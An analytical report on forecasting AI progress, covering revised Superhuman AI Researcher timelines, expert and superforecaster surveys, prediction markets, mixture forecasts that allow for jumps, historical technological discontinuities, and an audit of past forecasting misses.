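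The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues had interpreted METR's estimate to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They responded by discarding all simulations that did not match it. In those that remained, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also made several simpler extrapolations:

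| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

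The filtering is a standard way to learn from new data, but its result deserves caution. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, either an unusual set of inputs was correct or the model has a structural fault. Filtering can find the best inputs, but it cannot fix the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for a structural fault and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because progress in many of the surviving simulations had been too abrupt. The simple extrapolations are not fully independent checks, since most of them use Anthropic's internal data or its employees' estimates.

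Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz worries that some forecasters are overreacting, and notes that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. For example, one new estimate moved the group's forecasts more than the arrival of several new models had in the spring.

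### Asking experts and crowds

A panel of forecasters can consider evidence that no equation includes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that regularly collects numerical forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and others. It also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the survey the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

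That survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated the probability that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this agreement if it happened. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065.

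The year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which is easy to miss. With an 80 per cent chance that it does, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent. Halfway between the published years for 50 and 75 per cent is about 2057. This is approximate, because the medians of separate answers may not match any one person's forecast.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of such surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring on earlier numbers. Asking the same people repeatedly can separate changes of mind from changes in who responds.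 Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on a scale of technological importance.

LEAP settles vague questions according to its panel's future opinion, which has also caused confusion. One early question asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. A respondent who answers 25 per cent may be almost certain that most panelists will choose something else, so the answer does not mean a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported such answers as probabilities and revised its report after critics objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

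Questions with a measured outcome avoid this problem and can reveal what experts assume about the trend. In spring 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every 216 days, more than twice as long as METR had measured for the 50 per cent horizon since 2024, so the experts expected a slowdown. (An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.)

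Panels usually don't ask about unknown advances separately, so nobody can see how much weight those advances received in each person's overall answer. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about a mechanism. The institute designed the survey to collect forecasts about AI speeding up AI development.

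How an organiser combines forecasts affects the tail. The median ignores how far the extreme answers lie from the rest. Pooling, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also uses, averages everyone's probability distributions and so keeps the tail. If one forecaster in ten gives a jump a 50 per cent chance and the others give it 1 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the pooled chance is about 6 per cent. Combining more forecasts does not always help. In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a combination of the ten best AI forecasting programs performed about as well as professional human forecasters, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a combination of all 274 programs trailed by 12 points (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

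Prediction markets combine judgements through prices. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet on ranges of scores. A snapshot from before Claude Fable 5.2's release has a median of about 172 and gives a 14 per cent chance to 180 or more. The rules cover what happens if Epoch changes its method, which is a real possibility because Barry introduced a new version of the index in November. The prices give a full distribution but do not show whether traders expect a new algorithmic method, a larger training run or a change in the index's scale.

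### Building a forecast that includes jumps

A forecaster can show the allowance for unknown advances with a mixture forecast, which averages several possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In an illustrative example, ECI is 174 in November 2026 and the trend is 14 points a year, which gives 202 in November 2028. Ordinary errors in this example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

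The forecaster next gives each year a 10 per cent chance of a large advance. The chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 per cent. The chance of two is 1 per cent, which is small enough to ignore. An advance has a 50 per cent chance of adding 7 points, a 30 per cent chance of adding 14 and a 20 per cent chance of adding 28. At the old pace, these gains would take six months, one year and two years.

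The average advance is worth 13.3 points, so a 19 per cent chance of one adds 2.5 points to the expected score. If similar advances helped to produce the past trend, the forecaster has to subtract those 2.5 points first, and the future without a jump is then centred on 199.5 instead of 202. The table compares the results with and without this correction:

| Forecast for November 2028 | Trend only | Jumps added, trend unchanged | Jumps added, trend corrected |
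|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 194 | 194 | 192 |
| Median | 202 | 203 | 201 |
| 95th percentile | 210 | 220 | 218 |
| Chance of 216 or more | 0.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The correction moves the median by about one point, or less than a month of progress, but raises the chance of being at least a full year ahead of the trend about twentyfold. A two-year forecast can therefore leave out jumps if the goal is a single best guess, but not if it will be used to decide how early safeguards must be ready.

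Over longer periods, even the median becomes sensitive to jumps. If a large advance has a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65 per cent. Correcting the trend keeps the expected score the same, but the forecast depends heavily on the number and size of the advances.

The mixture can also include the change in slope that Kokotajlo suggested. Suppose an advance in May 2027 raises the annual pace from 14 points to 22, the same 8-point increase Epoch found between ordinary and reasoning models. The ECI would then be 12 points above the old trend in November 2028 and 20 points above a year later. A forecaster who models every advance as a one-time gain will assign too little probability to very high scores at long horizons.

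### Where the inputs could come from

A forecaster could estimate the yearly chance of a large algorithmic advance by counting past ones, but there are very few to count. If the transformer and reasoning training were the only large advances in the twelve years to 2026, the estimate is about 15 per cent a year. Assuming such advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 40 per cent. The count also depends on hindsight, because people remember the methods that succeeded and choose the threshold for "large" after seeing them.

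Forecasters can estimate the size of a jump by converting its compute-equivalent gain into months of progress. Effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, so the central estimate of a 10-fold gain from reasoning training equals 11 months of progress, but its range of 1 to 100 equals zero to 22 months. The transformer's average gain of 7 equals 9 months, while the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for large training runs equals 28. Even the size of advances that researchers have studied for years is uncertain by more than a year of progress.

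A panel could estimate both inputs directly if the question specified the trend line, the date and the minimum excess over that trend. The panel could also use an advance of known size as a reference, for example by estimating the chance of another gain within two years as large as the one from reasoning training. The panelists would still be drawing on the same few historical cases, so agreement among them would not make their estimates much more reliable.

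The yearly chance of a large advance may also change over time. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and large advances become more frequent in proportion, a yearly chance of 10 per cent rises to 1 − 0.9^1.7, or about 16 per cent. The ordinary trend would speed up too, so the forecaster would have to change both parts of the mixture based on one uncertain estimate of the research speedup.

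## How often trends have broken, and how forecasts fared

AI has had only two or three large advances, so forecasters have to estimate the yearly chance of another from the records of other technologies, some of which go back centuries. They have also published enough predictions about AI with specific dates that we can compare some of them with what happened.

### Jumps in other technologies

The most detailed count of broken trends is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020. The group looked for inventions reputed to be sudden breakthroughs, chose measures on which each might have caused a jump, and gathered historical data on 38 trends. It then calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose records had been rising by two units a year and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A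 new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five, so it would be 95 years early.

The team counted advances that came at least 10 years early, and called them large if they came at least 100 years early. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
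|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps, because some affected several trends. One of the ten, the development of nuclear weapons, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress.

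Large robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent). This share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, each of these trends averaged only about one large robust jump per thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a separate count and found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8 per cent.

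Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 11 had a jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. None of the six trends that came close to measuring what a product is for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, had a jump that large. An index that averages many AI benchmarks is probably more like these six trends, while a score on one unusual test is probably more like the single-feature trends.

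The study found no jump of even 10 years in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, though the trend before AlexNet covered only two years of competition results. Ten years is also a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. At the pace of 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning training, a 10-year jump would be 60 points on the ECI, more than the entire rise since GPT-4. AI Impacts' figures suggest that a jump of a century is very unlikely in any given year, but they are little help in estimating the likelihood of the jumps of six months to two years that matter for most AI forecasts.

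### What caused the jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large robust jumps, two of which involved a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Two pilots did this in 1919, flying about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. In 1903, an aeroplane with enough range and the speed of the Wright brothers' first machine would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

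The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by aircraft. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Similarly, AI forecasters can track the error rate per step to predict jumps on tasks that need many reliable steps.

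Spending contributed to at least one jump. The Manhattan Project, which developed the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. But nuclear weapons also used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material, so we can't attribute the jump to spending alone.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve a forecaster fits. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola fitted to their sizes puts the same ship only 11 to 13 years early. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph was thousands of years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster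 for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps began a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a 1987 discovery that came 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. AI Impacts also found that the number of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

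### Jumps in heavily optimised fields

Shah and colleagues use AI Impacts' results to support Google DeepMind's assumption that general AI capabilities will not jump relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. They argue that when thousands of researchers work on a valuable goal, the work divides into many smaller problems. If 20 problems contribute equally, and one team makes ten years of progress on its problem in a year while the other 19 advance at their normal rate, total progress that year is (19 + 10)/20, or 1.45 years. The gain is smaller still if the system needs all 20 parts to work well together, because the other 19 become bottlenecks. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves fewer large gains for later.

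The historical evidence fits this argument only loosely. AI Impacts measured jumps relative to progress over time, so a sudden rise in spending could produce one. Without such cases, jumps relative to inputs would be even rarer, which would support Shah and colleagues' argument. *Continuity Assumptions* makes a similar point about AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort than against time.

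Their evidence from AI is stronger, but it mostly concerns larger versions of the same kind of model. They searched for tasks on which performance rose from chance to over 90 per cent in one step of scaling and found only a few, including a set of mathematical word problems for GPT-3 and Hindsight Neglect for GPT-4. Both steps took roughly ten times the training compute. On broad collections of tasks, a study they cite could predict scores after a tenfold increase in compute to within 20 percentage points.

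New training methods can produce larger steps, as reasoning training did in competition mathematics with little additional training compute. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most scaling studies hold other methods fixed, and that improvements in post-training might produce larger jumps. They consider it unlikely, but possible, that a new training method would follow its own scaling law and start well above the old one. They say a change of paradigm would force them to rethink their whole approach to safety.

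Other writers doubt that the past is a good guide here. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and Doom 1*, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but gives examples of it happening, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, does not think it is safe to assume continuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to expect large jumps more often in AI than in other technologies, but calls this an open question.

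Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises in safety planning if the surprises are rare, moderate in size and confined to a narrow ability. Reasoning training is a borderline case because its gains were very uneven, but it also made a broad index of capability rise faster.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether this faster rise was real. The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. To each they fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation:

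| Curve | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for each group | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with a possible break | One or two straight segments | The data decide whether and when the pace changed |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
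| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t0 |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on later data. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on all later models. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They prepared the data in four ways to check that the result did not depend on how they selected models, and left out parts of the data to see whether the ranking changed.

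The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study shows that progress sped up but not which curve it will follow. Splitting the data at reasoning models was also an idea that came from hindsight, so its success in the test does not mean that anyone could have predicted the break in June 2024.

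On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models taking this test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

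The study also does not isolate reasoning training as the cause. At about the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and models began writing out their reasoning. These changes are too closely linked to separate their effects with a trend line.

### Two estimates of the same break

Epoch AI estimated in one analysis that growth in the ECI sped up from about 8 points a year to 15, and in another that it sped up from 6 to 14. The analyses differ mainly in the period they cover and in how they fit the trend lines.

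| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower pace, points a year | 8.3 (90 per cent interval 6–11) | 6 |
| Faster pace, points a year | 15.5 (90 per cent interval 13–18) | 14 |
| Start of the faster trend | April 2024, chosen by the fit | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |

Epoch AI obtained the first pair by fitting one line to the best score at each date and allowing its slope to change once. For the second, it fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning training. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

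A joined line cannot contain such a gap, so it has to start climbing earlier to reach the level of the first reasoning models by September. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, about seven months before any reasoning model existed. The bend in April is therefore probably a product of the method rather than the result of an event that month.

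The two fits give different estimates of the slower pace because only the joined fit includes models older than GPT-4. In these data the best score rose by about 22 points between December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, then by less than 2 in the following 13 months. The joined line averages these two periods, while the separate lines leave out the first. The best score rose as fast in that first period as it has with reasoning models, so part of the acceleration may be a recovery from an unusually slow year. The early scores are very uncertain, though. The 90 per cent interval for Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110.

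The separate lines have since been tested. Epoch AI fitted them to data it had collected by 1 September 2026 and published a 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the line gives about 168, with an interval of about 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the upper edge. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the line but well within the interval. Epoch changed its scoring method in November, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude Fable 5.2 was just inside or just outside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is "just one data point".

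Extrapolations of the time horizon have missed by more. In early 2025, METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 56 minutes. At that pace, the best models would have reached a little under four hours by spring 2026. By then, their horizons had passed the 16 hours above which METR's tasks give unreliable results. The doubling time had shortened, and extrapolating from only the most recent year of data would have come closer.

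### Answers without written reasoning

One forecast from 2026 was out of date within months. *Think Fast* measured what language models can do without writing out any reasoning before they answer, and expressed the results as a 50 per cent time horizon, as METR does. Its median forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

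In September 2026 they ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning.) GPT-5.5, released in April, had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes. If the new estimate is right, the 2028 forecast came true more than a year early, and the end-of-decade forecast may have come true about three or more years early.

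The range is wide because many of the benchmarks had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37. When a model succeeds on nearly all tasks, long or short, the fitted curve of success against human time is almost flat, and a small change in the data can shift the estimated task length for 50 per cent success by hours. The researchers first estimated this length at 2.5 hours using the 31 benchmarks that require only a short answer, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 minutes to longer than any task in the collection.

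To make the curve fall, they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail all of them. The estimate dropped to 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave central estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which the model's performance did not vary, the estimate was 9 minutes.

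A commenter asked what evidence justified assuming that the model would fail completely on the long tasks, since its own results did not imply this. The researchers replied that the model still does badly on some short puzzles, scoring 31 per cent on sudoku and 15 per cent on the number puzzle KenKen, and would surely fail much longer ones. That is plausible, but it means the range of 15 to 40 minutes rests as much on judgement as on measurement. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone, falls in the same range.

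The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also weak if it relies on time horizons, because the interval for GPT-5.5's 3 minutes ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The benchmark scores show the improvement more clearly. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
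| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Turning instructions into computer commands | 77% | 85% |

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a different prompt, which told it to answer immediately, and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubt these changes affect the analysis. Their results show a large gain in a few months but don't show what caused it.

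### Forecasts about mathematics

Some of the largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google published results for its Minerva model, which scored 50.3 per cent.

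Minerva's results help separate the causes of this miss. Minerva was built from Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 8.8 per cent. Further training on scientific and mathematical text raised the score to 33.6 per cent, and majority voting raised it to 50.3 per cent. The forecasters missed the combined effect of better data and voting. Scale did not surprise them, since the largest ordinary model scored slightly below their prediction.

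The same forecasters overestimated progress on another benchmark. They expected models to correctly classify 70.4 per cent of small photographs that an adversary had subtly altered, and the best result was 66.6 per cent. They underestimated progress on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, where they predicted 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known participants in debates about AI risk, also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Around the end of 2021, Christiano, who generally expected smooth progress, gave it about an 8 per cent chance. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about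 two, because neither had called it likely.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were much further off. Their median estimate was that AI would take about 43 years, until around 2059, to routinely prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Given that rate, and because the survey question also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, the milestone as worded may not have been reached yet, but 2059 now looks decades too late.

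### Forecasts that were too fast

Earlier forecasters often made the opposite mistake. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine with roughly human ability in 1993, give or take ten years. He assumed that components would keep shrinking until a machine could match the number of neurons in the brain. Hardware kept improving, but nobody yet knew how to train a machine to use it.

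Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts contradicted each other and their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. A large share of the predictions put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

More recent forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates. The median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. These revisions show that the forecasters thought their earlier dates were too late, but the new dates could still prove too early.

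### Sorting the misses by cause

Forecasters learn little from a prediction if they record only whether it was too fast or too slow, without working out what would have corrected it.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New method | The error remains after putting in the compute that developers really used | Minerva on MATH |
| Faster spending | The error shrinks or disappears after putting in the real compute | Gemini 4 Argon, by Google DeepMind's account |
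| Threshold | The parts improved as expected, but the whole task suddenly became possible | First non-stop transatlantic flight |
| Poor test | The result changes when researchers add or remove tasks | GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning |

The Hindsight Neglect task may be an AI example of a threshold. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it scored over 90 per cent. However, GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in training as well as size, and OpenAI did not publish enough detail to separate the effects of the two.

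A single miss can have several causes. GPT-6 Astra's raw scores rose sharply, so the exhausted tests cannot explain the whole difference from the *Think Fast* forecast, although they prevent anyone from measuring it exactly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the rise came from new methods and how much from greater spending. Such misses would be easier to diagnose if forecasters published a table of predicted scores for different amounts of training compute, instead of one score for each date. If developers disclosed how much compute they had used, forecasters could then check which row applied.
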